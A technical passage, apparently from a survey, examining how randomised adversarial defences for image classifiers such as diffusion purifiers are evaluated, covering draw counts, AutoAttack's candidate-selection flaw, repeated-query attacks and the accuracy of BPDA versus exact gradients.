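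That test gives no particular reason to choose 50 draws, because averaging narrows the spread of both logits and the share of clear differences would keep growing with N for almost any defence. Fifty draws are enough, in their account, when the true class is well separated from its strongest rival, but fewer would often be enough for those images, and 50 may be too few for difficult ones. With two classes, a vote of 50 draws gives the same answer less than 95% of the time if p is between roughly 38% and 62%.

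### Why stopping at the first mistake overstates success

An attack on a randomised defence may test the current image after every step and stop as soon as the defence misclassifies it. This saves time and is sound for a deterministic classifier, because an image that fools it once will fool it again. But a randomised defence can misclassify an image by chance, and the more steps the attack takes, the more likely this is to happen at least once.

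Suppose an attack is useless and the defence stays right on 99% of draws however long the attack runs. Over 100 steps with one test each, the probability that the defence never makes a mistake on an image is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The log would list 63% of the images as broken, although the defence would still classify them correctly on 99% of new draws.

Restarts cause the same problem. Suppose an evaluator generates ten candidates per image, and the defence classifies each one correctly 90% of the time. If the evaluator tests each candidate once, the defence will misclassify at least one of the ten in 65% of cases. Reporting that error as the result uses the same draw twice, first to select the candidate and then to score it.

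Du and colleagues avoid this by scoring saved images on new draws, separately from the attack. For PGD they save the last image, and for APGD the misclassified image with the highest loss. Neither choice depends on catching the first mistake. Rescoring is much faster than the attack because it needs no gradients. For the energy-based purifier, it took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the standard evaluation. Other researchers can also use the saved images to try a different N without repeating an attack that may have taken days.

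Stopping early also produces worse adversarial examples. Du and colleagues plot one case in which the loss was much lower at the first mistake than after about 20 steps. An attack that stopped at the first mistake would look stronger in its own log, but it would save a weaker image than if it had continued.

They applied their scoring to DiffAttack, an attack on diffusion purifiers that adds a second loss, computed inside the purifier, to the classification loss. *DiffAttack* (2023) had already noted that single classifications are unreliable, describing each one as a random trial with some chance of being correct. It argues that an attack should keep raising the loss to lower that chance.

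| Purifier, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | DiffAttack, as published | DiffAttack, rescored at N = 1 | DiffAttack, rescored at N = 50 | Du and colleagues, N = 1 | Du and colleagues, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Discrete diffusion | 54.69% | 64.70% | 67.65% | 40.20% | 35.29% |

After rescoring, DiffPure's accuracy is 8.6 points above the published figure with one draw and 14.7 points above it with 50. Du and colleagues attribute such differences to the scoring, but the published figures come from the original paper's runs, so the choice of images and details of the code may explain part of the gap. The original test of the discrete purifier probably left out images that the defence already got wrong, because it started from 100% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 85.68% in the rerun at N = 1.

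The comparison between N = 1 and N = 50 better isolates the effect of N because it uses the same attack and images. Six of the 14.7 points for DiffPure come from the change in N alone. Voting raised accuracy under DiffAttack because most images stayed above the turning point, but lowered it under the stronger attack, which had pushed more images below that point.

The number of draws greatly affects how much better the new attack appears. With one draw, it leaves DiffPure 9.8 points less robust than DiffAttack does. With 50 draws, the difference is 18.8 points, the improvement that Du and colleagues highlight. The new attack is stronger in both cases, but almost half of the highlighted margin comes from using 50 draws instead of one.

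### What counts as a fair match

Some researchers give the attack and the defence the same number of draws. Wesego and Rooshenas do this in *TARO* (2026), which uses 20 draws on both sides and calls this setting matched and computationally comparable. Its tests include a new run of AAOpt, a purifier the same two researchers introduced in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense* (2025). AAOpt improves the image in repeated small steps, guided by a diffusion model of ordinary images and a second model of adversarial perturbations. *TARO* describes the earlier evaluation of AAOpt as using 20 draws for the attack and a larger number for the defence, but it gives neither the larger number nor the reason for it.

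In the new run, AAOpt kept 85.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the two basic versions of TARO kept 88.27% and 88.57%. Using more than 20 draws would probably have raised all three scores, because accuracy this high means the attack left most images above the turning point. The change in N therefore matters more when comparing AAOpt's old and new scores than when comparing AAOpt with TARO.

When a defence averages its outputs over N draws, there is a good technical argument for using N draws in the attack too. The attacker can treat each group of N draws as a single draw, and the gradient of the loss of their average output is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the defence's expected loss. With a larger group, the attack would target a less variable defence than the real one. Däubener and Fischer point out that this distinction disappears when the loss is linear in the outputs,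 such as the lead of a fixed wrong class, because averaging before or after the loss then gives the same gradient.

But this argument supports using groups of N draws, not limiting the attacker to one group per step. An attacker may need to average over several groups to get a reliable gradient, or averaging may be unnecessary because errors cancel over many steps. Both M = N = 1 and M = N = 100 would satisfy the rule. The attacker also does more computation than the defence even when M = N. With 20 steps and 20 draws per step, the attacker computes 400 gradients for one image, while the defence makes 20 forward passes to classify it.

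A more demanding standard requires enough draws on each side to make the result stable. Du and colleagues apply it to the defence, using N = 50 for scoring and keeping M at 20. The standard's main advantage is that two laboratories scoring the same saved images should get nearly the same number. It also prevents a lucky or unlucky draw from deciding a close comparison.

However, a weak attack can also give very stable results. These tests varied N but not M, so they do not show that 20 attack draws were enough. Using a large N can also mean testing a defence that nobody would run. The published accuracy of DiffPure on unaltered images, 89.02%, almost equals the 89.00% that Du and colleagues measured with one draw and is well below their 93.33% with 50. The original version therefore probably purified each image once, and the score at N = 50 is for a version that needs 50 times as much computation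 per image.

The best rule for judging a particular system is to use the N that it will use in practice and to raise M until the attack stops improving. A designer decides how much computation to use on each answer, and an attacker who works offline has no reason to use the same amount. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* uses eight draws per attack step but averages over 100 noisy copies when it scores randomised smoothing. Under this rule, 100 is fine if a real detector would average over 100 copies, but the eight attack draws, chosen to limit computation, may not be enough.

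This rule is harder to apply to research prototypes, which often have no deployed version. The evaluator then has to take N from the paper's proposed design, and should use the same N for every figure. Otherwise a paper could quote the accuracy on unaltered images with 50 draws, the robust accuracy with whichever N gave the better result, and the running time with one draw. Searching for a sufficient M also takes a lot of computation, and a defence that answers from one draw still needs repeated scoring for a precise result.

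If the aim is to rank several defences, an evaluator may instead give each the same amount of computation. Users have to choose among defences they have the computing power to run, and a purifier that needs 50 draws to beat a rival's single draw may not be worth using. Giving each defence the same number of draws does not equalise computation, because a draw can take longer with one defence than with another. *TARO* reports that in a timing test with five purification steps on CIFAR-10, AAOpt took 1.05 seconds per batch and the simplest version of TARO took 1.38 seconds. At those speeds, equal computation would allow AAOpt about 26 draws for every 20 made by that version of TARO.

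Although it is reasonable to limit defences to equal computation, it is a poor way to limit the attacks on them. Under a fixed time limit, an attack computes fewer gradients against a slow defence, which makes that defence look more robust. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, one attack on the energy-based purifier took 4.5 days and one on DiffPure took nine, so a limit of 4.5 days would have halved the attack on DiffPure. In the extreme case, the audio study left WavePurifier out of the adaptive test because each evaluation needs three diffusion passes. Readers cannot tell from such a comparison whether the slow defence would have survived.

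### Attackers who can try again

All these rules assume that the defence classifies the attacked image once. An attacker can keep submitting the same image until the defence misclassifies it. Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. Their attacker needs no gradients and sees only the label the defence returns.

An image with p = 60% looks fairly safe when the defence takes a vote, but not when the attacker can try repeatedly. The table shows the chance that the attacker gets at least one wrong answer.

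| How the defence answers | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 40% | 99.4% |
| Vote of 51 | 7% | 53% |
| Vote of 101 | 2% | 19% |

For images above the turning point, a defender can offset an attacker's repeated tries by using more draws. With two classes, a vote over N draws is wrong with probability at most exp(−2N(p − ½)²). If p is 60%, 265 draws per answer keep the attacker's chance of success below 5% over ten tries, and 495 draws do so over a thousand. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries, but it grows much faster as p approaches one half. For images below one half, a larger vote only helps the attacker.

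Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of every test image, shuffled the answers and split them into groups that each produced one vote. This let them estimate how often the defence would fail for many values of N without running it again. The images had no optimised perturbation, so every mistake came from the defence's own noise. Accuracy fell with repeated tries at every group size.

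A version that reused the same noise kept its accuracy, because every try gave the same answer. This advantage holds only on average over noise patterns, although Lucas and colleagues describe it as guaranteed. If p is 60%, four patterns out of ten give a wrong answer for the image on the first try and on every later one. A defence that draws new noise on each try could still get that image right once.

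Reusing the noise is a sensible precaution only if the defence can resist stronger attacks without the randomness. Lucas and colleagues therefore ran PGD against random and fixed versions of three defences. For smoothing, the two versions had the same robust accuracy once each vote used about five copies. They conclude that the defence's strength comes from combining answers at several points near the image rather than from the unpredictability of the noise. The two versions of an energy-based defence also had nearly equal robust accuracy, whether it ran one, two or five purifications in parallel.

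The results for DiffPure were less clear. Under AutoAttack's APGD, it kept 88% accuracy when it drew new noise every time, 67% when it always used the same starting noise, and 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns. With three patterns, accuracy was the same as with new noise. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of the robustness comes from removing noise rather than from randomness.

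However, the attack on the random version barely worked, since 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the accuracy came from real protection or from spoiled gradients. The jump from 67% to 83% with only one extra pattern suggests that spoiled gradients contributed, because each gradient came from one pattern and the next prediction from the other.

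A short cycle of patterns would still limit what an attacker could gain by submitting the same image repeatedly. With three patterns there are at most three different answers, so tries after the third gain nothing. If each pattern independently gives the right answer 90% of the time, there is a 73% chance that every answer is right, however many times the attacker tries. With new noise on every try, the defence would eventually make a mistake.

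## Head-to-head comparisons with AutoAttack

Many evaluators run AutoAttack, a ready-made set of attacks with fixed settings, instead of building a PGD attack by hand. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) to remove the tuning that evaluators often got wrong. They ran it on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. However, AutoAttack has often looked much weaker than PGD-EOT against diffusion purifiers.

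### Four attacks and an automatic step size

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks finds an adversarial example:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a second loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), in nine runs that each aim for a different wrong class.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine target classes.
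- Square, the gradient-free attack, with 5,000 queries.

The DLR loss makes up for a weakness of cross-entropy, whose gradient almost vanishes when a classifier is very sure of its answer. A network can get into this state merely by multiplying all its logits by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. The basic form of DLR is

DLR = −(true class's logit − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

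where z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. A constant factor cancels out of this ratio, so it cannot flatten the gradient. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but only 41.16% with the targeted form of DLR.

APGD differs from plain PGD mainly in how it sets the step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, large enough to carry a pixel value from one limit to the other. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, as a form of momentum. In a run of 100 steps, APGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

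1. The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review.
2. The highest loss so far has not improved since the last review, and APGD did not halve the step size then.

After halving its step size, APGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. The early large steps explore the whole perturbation budget, and the later small ones refine the best image.

APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 deterministic models. On average, though, it left 54.00% accuracy, only slightly below the 54.84% left by the PGD variant that most often did best. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule.

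### The version for randomised defences

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each APGD step and run APGD once with each of its two losses, without target classes. This takes up to 4,000 gradients per image, the same number as PGD-EOT with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. Square accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes, and it stops after 1,000 iterations because each one takes longer.

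The AutoAttack evaluation of randomised defences leaves out FAB because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a small change in the defence's random draw can undo the attack. Against one randomised defence, accuracy was 63.07% under FAB and 11.69% under APGD with cross-entropy loss.

The randomised version of AutoAttack found accuracy below the published figure in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests, but only three provide much evidence about averaging. The other six used a family of models whose randomness had little effect, so Croce and Hein attacked the simplest member without averaging and reused the resulting images on the others. In the remaining three tests, accuracy fell from 51.48% to 45.56%, from 52.8% to 26.3% and from 40.8% to 18.2%. None of the defences was a diffusion purifier.

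### AutoAttack against diffusion purifiers

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared the two attacks on 512 CIFAR-10 images. PGD-EOT ran for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100, both with 20 draws per step. They tested DiffPure and ADP, an earlier purifier that adds noise to the image and then cleans it in up to eight steps.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *ADBM*, using exact gradients and a faster version of DiffPure that removes noise in five steps. They also tested an ℓ1 budget, which caps the sum of the changes to all pixel values. Their ℓ2 budget was 1, twice Lee and Kim's. The table shows robust accuracy.

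| Comparison | Purifier and budget | PGD-EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure, ℓ∞ | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | ADP, ℓ∞ | 33.48% | 59.53% |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure, ℓ2 | 79.45% | 81.70% |
| Lee and Kim | ADP, ℓ2 | 73.32% | 79.57% |
| Li and colleagues | Fast DiffPure, ℓ∞ | 42.2% | 62.70% |
| Li and colleagues | Fast DiffPure, ℓ1 | 44.3% | 53.91% |
| Li and colleagues | Fast DiffPure, ℓ2 | 60.8% | 63.87% |

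PGD-EOT was stronger in every row, by up to 26 points. Better gradients cannot explain this, because both attacks had the same kind of gradient within each comparison. PGD did have the advantage of using all 4,000 gradients in a single long run, whereas AutoAttack divided the same number between two losses.

PGD-EOT was probably close to its limit at 200 steps and 20 draws. On the original DiffPure, Li and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 45.83% with those settings, 45.64% with 40 draws and 46.16% with 400 steps. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues did not double both settings at once, so a larger attack might still lower the accuracy.

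Other attacks that search for a minimal change also did badly, as expected from the argument against FAB. At the ℓ2 budget of 1, the fast DiffPure kept 74.8% accuracy under C&W and 78.3% under DeepFool, although both attacks used 1,000 steps and 20 draws. Lee and Kim ran FAB and Square on their own purifier, whose accuracy fell only from 90.16% on unaltered images to 89.18% under FAB and 89.38% under Square. Anyone evaluating such a purifier therefore has to rely on AutoAttack's two APGD runs.

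### Whether noise misleads the step-size rule

Li and colleagues suggest that random draws may disrupt APGD's step-size rule, which compares losses from successive steps, each computed with different draws. In the extreme case where the differences are pure noise, the loss rises on about half the steps. The chance that it rises on 75% of the first 22 steps, as needed to avoid a halving, is then below 1%, and APGD halves its step size at nearly every review. With a budget of 8/255, the step shrinks from 16/255 to 1/255 after step 70 and to an eighth of that after step 93.

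But smaller steps late in a noisy attack can be useful, because they limit how far a single bad gradient moves the image. Even on this schedule, the last 30 steps could together move a pixel by almost 16/255, the full width of the budget. Returning to the image with the highest loss so far may do more harm. When losses are noisy, the highest one is often due to the defence's random draw, so going back to that image can undo real progress.

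Du and colleagues ran the best available test of this explanation. They compared APGD and PGD, using exact gradients and the same number of steps and draws for both. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was as follows.

| Purifier | APGD, N = 1 | PGD, N = 1 | APGD, N = 50 | PGD, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 45.69% | 43.53% | 42.75% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion | 40.20% | 41.56% | 35.29% | 35.48% |
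| Energy-based | 7.84% | 8.43% | 6.08% | 6.08% |

The running text of their paper swaps the two DiffPure figures at N = 50, giving 42.75% for PGD and 41.76% for APGD. The mistake hardly matters, because the difference is only five images. No gap in the table exceeds 2.2 points, and neither attack is consistently ahead. If noise had seriously disrupted APGD's step-size rule, APGD would have been far behind on all three purifiers.

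These tests used APGD alone, with the researchers' own method of saving and scoring images. They therefore rule out the step-size rule as the main cause of a gap of 17 to 26 points, but a fault elsewhere in AutoAttack could still explain it.

### A fault in how AutoAttack selects images

Liu and colleagues found a fault in AutoAttack's published code. For each image, the code returns either the original or the result of one of the attacks. It tests each candidate once and accepts it as adversarial if the defence misclassifies it. For a randomised defence, this is as unreliable as stopping an attack at the first mistake, and it can also discard a strong adversarial example that the defence happens to classify correctly.

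Suppose two attacks each produce an image that the defence classifies correctly on 40% of draws, and the defence classifies the original correctly on 95%. The code tests each altered image once. There is a 16% chance that the defence classifies both correctly, in which case the code returns the original. On new draws, the defence will then classify the returned images correctly 49% of the time on average, which overstates its robustness because either attack alone reduces accuracy to 40%. The code's own tally would understate robustness, since it would count only 16% of such images as robust.

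The search can also end too soon. If the defence misclassifies the unaltered image or a weak candidate by chance, the code treats the image as broken and skips the remaining attacks.

The method described in 2020 was more careful than this code. When Croce and Hein combined attacks on randomised defences, they chose for each image the attack that did better on average over five runs.

To repair AutoAttack's code, Liu and colleagues tested each candidate 20 times and kept the one with the lowest accuracy. They compared the original and repaired versions with a small PGD-EOT attack of 20 steps and ten draws on CIFAR-10. The table includes two versions of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model, one of which removes noise without adding new randomness.

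| Purifier and budget | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, repaired | PGD-EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, ℓ∞ | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| Smaller, random removal, ℓ∞ | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| Smaller, deterministic removal, ℓ∞ | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |
| DiffPure, ℓ2 | 81.84% | 76.37% | 75.78% |
| Smaller, random removal, ℓ2 | 71.68% | 71.09% | 72.27% |
| Smaller, deterministic removal, ℓ2 | 77.15% | 70.70% | 71.68% |

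The repair lowered accuracy by up to 11 points and made AutoAttack slightly stronger than PGD-EOT in four of the six rows. AutoAttack's largest lead, 4.1 points, is uncertain because the same PGD-EOT attack left that purifier at 42.19% accuracy in another of the paper's tests.

However, the PGD-EOT attack in this table was weak, with only 200 gradients per image. A larger PGD-EOT attack, with 200 steps and 20 draws, left all three purifiers four to seven points less robust at the ℓ∞ budget than the repaired AutoAttack did. Selection therefore explains 44% to 69% of the gap between this larger attack and the original AutoAttack.

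The rest may come from splitting the gradients between two shorter runs, or from what each attack averages. AutoAttack averages the gradients of 20 separate losses, while Du and colleagues average the logits of the 20 draws and compute one loss from the result. Averaging the logits may have helped their APGD reach 42.75% on DiffPure. Changing one difference at a time would show which matters.

The repair can still leave a smaller error if the same 20 answers are used both to select an image and to score it. If the defence classifies each of two candidates correctly on exactly half of all draws, the lower of their two measured accuracies will average about 44%, six points too low. The selected image therefore needs to be scored on a separate set of draws. An evaluator could then also include PGD-EOT's images among the candidates and take the best attack for each image. But the repaired AutoAttack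 took nearly 25 hours on one purifier, five times as long as the small PGD-EOT attack, so Liu and colleagues used PGD-EOT for their other tests.

Single tests may also explain why, in the original DiffPure evaluation, AutoAttack's standard version sometimes left lower accuracy than its version for randomised defences. The standard version runs more attacks, which, like restarts, give the defence more chances to misclassify an image by accident. A lower score from the standard version on a random purifier is therefore not proof of a stronger attack unless the defence also misclassifies the saved images on new random draws.

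### Comparing purifiers with adversarially trained networks

None of these problems affects a deterministic network. The different attacks also tend to give similar results on adversarially trained networks. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 44.75% with the first APGD attack, 44.28% with the second and 44.75% with FAB, and 44.04% with all four attacks together. Such similar results from such different methods suggest that a better attack would lower the accuracy only slightly.

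Lee and Kim found that the order of the attacks reversed on these networks. AutoAttack left accuracy 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points lower than PGD did under the ℓ∞ budget, and 5.8 to 7.7 points lower under ℓ2. PGD ran for only 20 steps here, so a longer run would probably have narrowed the difference, but AutoAttack's second loss function gives it another advantage.

The reversal can change which kind of defence seems better. The next table shows the same study's results for one classifier size at 8/255. Lee and Kim's own purifier cleans each image eight times, with more noise in the later rounds.

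| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network | 66.01% | 63.38% |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 55.82% | 70.47% |

Under AutoAttack alone, DiffPure matches the adversarially trained network, and the new purifier scores seven points higher than the network. Under PGD alone, the network scores ten points higher than the new purifier. On the lower of each defence's two scores, the network leads by about 7.6 points.

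This is a reason to score the two kinds of defence with different attacks in the same table. Li and colleagues state that they use AutoAttack for adversarially trained networks and PGD-EOT for purifiers, because each is the strongest attack they know for that kind of defence. Using one attack for every defence favours whichever defence that attack handles badly, even though it looks fairer.

Even so, the scores in such a table are not equally reliable. Scores under different known attacks vary by a few points on most adversarially trained networks and by up to 20 on DiffPure, so a purifier's score is more likely to fall when someone finds a better attack. A narrow lead is therefore weak evidence that a purifier is more robust. On ImageNet at 4/255, Lee and Kim report 42.15% for their purifier and 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network, using only 20 steps of PGD on each. A longer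 attack could lower the purifier's score by more than that three-point lead.

Larger differences between defences are less likely to result from the choice of attack. The networks in the CIFAR-10 tests by Li and colleagues had been trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, and the best of them kept 70.72% accuracy under those attacks, compared with 47.7% for ADBM, the purifier that the paper introduces. But ADBM led by 49.6% to 12.06% under ℓ1 attacks and by 63.3% to 32.29% under ℓ2 attacks. Switching between AutoAttack and PGD-EOT had changed DiffPure's scores by ten points under ℓ1 and three points under ℓ2, far too little to account for ADBM's leads of 38 and 31 points.

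## Experiments on BPDA and other approximate gradients

PGD-EOT and AutoAttack both start from the gradients of individual draws. Averaging helps when those gradients vary at random, but not when a step such as rounding has no usable gradient or when computing the gradient takes too much memory. In those cases, evaluators use approximate gradients, and the choice of approximation has changed the measured robust accuracy of some defences by more than 40 percentage points.

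### Replacing the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the usual answer to a missing gradient. Suppose a defence turns the image x into u = D(x, θ) before classification. By the chain rule, the gradient for one draw is

exact gradient = Jᵀ · ∇L(u)

where J is a table of how much each output pixel of D changes with each input pixel, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. If D rounds pixel values, J is zero almost everywhere, and so is the gradient. BPDA runs the real defence forwards to obtain u, but takes J from a differentiable substitute.

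The most common substitute is the identity, a function that leaves the image unchanged. J then drops out:

BPDA gradient with the identity = ∇L(u)

The attacker runs the defence, differentiates the classifier at the defence's output and applies that gradient to the original image. The real defence has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. They also found that BPDA often needs more steps, because each step is slightly wrong.

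Against a defence that is both random and non-differentiable, an attacker can combine BPDA with EOT by computing a BPDA gradient for each of M draws and averaging them. The expected squared error of this average is

‖b‖² + v/M

where v is the variance between draws and b is the bias, the difference between the average BPDA gradient and the true average gradient. More draws shrink only the second term.

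An example with two pixels shows how much a biased gradient can weaken an attack. Suppose a defence replaces both pixels with their mean, and the loss rises by 3 for each unit added to the first output pixel and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. The exact gradient leads the attacker to raise both input pixels by δ, which raises the loss by 2δ. The identity gradient is (3, −1), so a signed step raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount. This leaves the mean and the loss unchanged, however many draws or steps the attacker uses.

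### Substitutes for BaRT's transformations

BaRT's designers evaluated it with BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each random transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence, since the original code and weights were not public, and compared this approach with using the identity as the approximation and with using exact gradients. They used 40 steps of PGD with EOT on Imagenette at 16/255. The table shows the defence's robust accuracy with nearly all of its transformations and with only the differentiable ones.

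| Gradient | 26 transformations | 21 differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained substitutes for most transformations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for all | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact wherever possible, trained substitutes elsewhere | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The trained networks did worse than the identity, although they were meant to be better approximations. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four reasons:

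- Each output pixel of the imitating network depends only on input pixels up to about 11 places away. The images are 224 pixels wide, and cropping can move a pixel much further than that.
- Training may have stopped at a poor solution.
- The networks learned from unaltered images, but during the attack they receive images that other transformations have already changed.
- The gradient passes through several transformations in a row, so one bad substitute can spoil the whole result.

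The training objective may also be part of the problem. It makes the network's output match the transformed image, but an attack needs accurate gradients, and two functions can have similar values but very different gradients.

With the best available gradients, the two versions of BaRT are almost equally robust. The non-differentiable transformations therefore seem to have added little protection while making the defence harder to test. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that designers of such defences use only differentiable transformations. This would make results more reliable, but defences that need rounding or compression would still lack a good test.

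### Getting a gradient through a long purifier

Diffusion purifiers are differentiable, but backpropagating through them takes a lot of memory. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every layer until the backward pass has used them, and DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, each a complete pass through a deep network. Du and colleagues ran tests on a single CIFAR-10 image and found that memory use grew in proportion to the number of purification steps. A 16-gigabyte graphics card had enough memory for at most 150 of the energy-based purifier's 1,500 steps.

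Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method in the original DiffPure evaluation to limit memory use. It treats purification as a differential equation and solves a second equation that carries both the image and its gradient back from the purified output to the input, so the computer does not need to store the steps in between. The gradient is exact in theory, but numerical errors in the solver can make it inaccurate. The method also requires a continuous process, so it does not apply to purifiers defined as a fixed series of separate steps.

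Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. With ten steps instead of 100, for example, ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker uses the short process to compute gradients and the full defence to score the result. How closely the two agree depends on the rule for removing noise. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure with DDIM, a rule designed to skip steps. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 91.79% and 93.50% with one to 100 steps. With the usual random rule, accuracy fell from 90.49% at 100 steps to 68.75% at five.

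The segment-wise method in *DiffAttack* uses every diffusion step but stores only the image after each one. It then works backwards, recomputing one segment at a time, differentiating it and freeing the memory. Memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps. The attack's second loss pushes the image at each denoising step away from the equally noisy image produced while noise was being added. Gradients can vanish over a purifier's thousands of layers, and those from a loss at intermediate steps pass through fewer of them.

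Du and colleagues use gradient checkpointing, a general technique for saving memory, with the ordinary classification loss:

1. Run the purifier forwards, saving the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image.
3. Load the image from before the last step, repeat that step with the saved noise and differentiate it.
4. Multiply this derivative by the gradient so far, free the memory and move one step back.
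5. Continue until the gradient reaches the original image.

The recomputation roughly doubles the running time compared with ordinary backpropagation. Where memory allowed a direct comparison, the gradients agreed to within about one part in a million.

### How much the approximation matters

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) also compared these methods in *DiffBreak*, using their own checkpointing code. The next table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in three studies. Lee and Kim scored one draw per image, Du and colleagues averaged 50, and Kassis and colleagues took a majority vote of ten. The classifiers and attacks also differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

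| Gradient | Lee and Kim | Du and colleagues | Kassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% | 86.08% | 72.27% |
| Adjoint | 74.38% | 91.67% | not reported |
| Surrogate | 46.84% | 50.59% | 43.75% |
| Exact | not reported | 41.76% | 39.45% |

BPDA and the adjoint method miss most of the vulnerability in every study that tried them. In tests by Du and colleagues, BPDA left accuracy 44 points higher than the exact attack did. Both attacks averaged over 20 draws per step, so noise between draws cannot explain the gap.

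The surrogate process comes much closer to exact gradients, but the remaining gap is hard to measure. Kassis and colleagues found a gap of 4.3 points, which amounts to 11 images out of 256. Du and colleagues found a larger gap of almost nine points, but their surrogate test started from 87.06% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 93.33% in the exact test, so the two tests probably used slightly different defences. The surrogate attack took about four minutes per image, compared with 18 for exact gradients and 23 for the adjoint method, which makes it a reasonable first test. The adjoint method was both slower and weaker than checkpointing.

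Other purifiers show the same pattern. GDMP steers each denoising step towards the original input. Lee and Kim measured its robust accuracy as 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% with the surrogate process. Du and colleagues, again averaging over 20 draws for the attack and 50 for scoring, measured 76.47% for the discrete diffusion purifier under BPDA and 35.48% with exact gradients. The energy-based purifier's fall from 49.80% to 6.08% came from the same comparison.

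In one test, Lee and Kim removed randomness from the comparison by using SODEF, a deterministic defence based on a differential equation. The network had 53.69% robust accuracy without SODEF. With SODEF, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.76% using approximate gradients from the adjoint method but 49.28% using direct backpropagation, so the approximation hid a loss of robustness.

### Why BPDA fails on diffusion purifiers

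*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* offered an explanation in July 2026 for why the identity approximation suits some purifiers better than others, based on maps of how purifiers change clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression preserve most of an image's structure, so treating them as the identity works fairly well. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity approximates them poorly.

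This fits the measurements above, but how much a purifier changes a clean image is only indirect evidence about its slope. A blur can leave a smooth picture almost unchanged and still erase the pixel-level pattern that an attack adds, as in the two-pixel example. Comparing the identity gradient with the exact gradient for each purifier would be a more direct test.

Another part of the explanation, according to Kassis and colleagues, is that an attacker using the identity gradient looks for changes that would fool the classifier if they survived purification. With the exact gradient, the attacker instead looks for changes that make the purifier turn the image into one the classifier gets wrong. They argue that attacking the purifier in this way undermines the usual theoretical case for purification, which assumes that the diffusion model produces natural images of the right class whatever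 the input.

BPDA remains in use because it needs only a forward pass through the purifier. Checkpointing needs two forward passes and a backward one, which is roughly four times as much computation if a backward pass takes as much as two forward passes. The October 2026 study of purification for detecting fake speech still used BPDA with EOT for this reason. We cannot infer from results on images how much this raised the study's robust accuracy, since sound purifiers may behave differently, but its scores need to be checked with exact or surrogate gradients on at least a few recordings.

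### When the exact gradient is no better

The energy-based purifier is a warning that an exact gradient can also be useless. Each of its steps has the form

next image = image − (η²/2) · ∇U(image) + η · noise

where U is the energy and η sets the step size. To differentiate this step, the attacker needs the second derivatives of U. The original model used an activation function called leaky ReLU, which consists of two straight lines, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The exact derivative of every step is then the identity, and the exact gradient through all 1,500 steps is the same as the BPDA gradient.

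This is why Du and colleagues retrained the model with a smooth activation function. The retrained model's low accuracy shows that a very similar defence is weak. The original model kept 53.5% accuracy in their BPDA test, and its accuracy under a better attack remains unknown. One such attack would use the original model for the forward pass and a copy with smooth activations for the backward pass. This would also be BPDA, but with a better substitute than the identity. Athalye and colleagues had noted that BPDA can improve the gradient even when a network is differentiable.

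### The dispute over DiffAttack

*DiffAttack* says its segment-wise method applies the chain rule one step at a time, which would make the gradient exact. It reports that its attack lowers DiffPure's robust accuracy about 24 points further than the adjoint attack does, and a discrete purifier's about 20 points further than BPDA does. However, both purifiers had higher robust accuracy when Du and colleagues rescored the attack.

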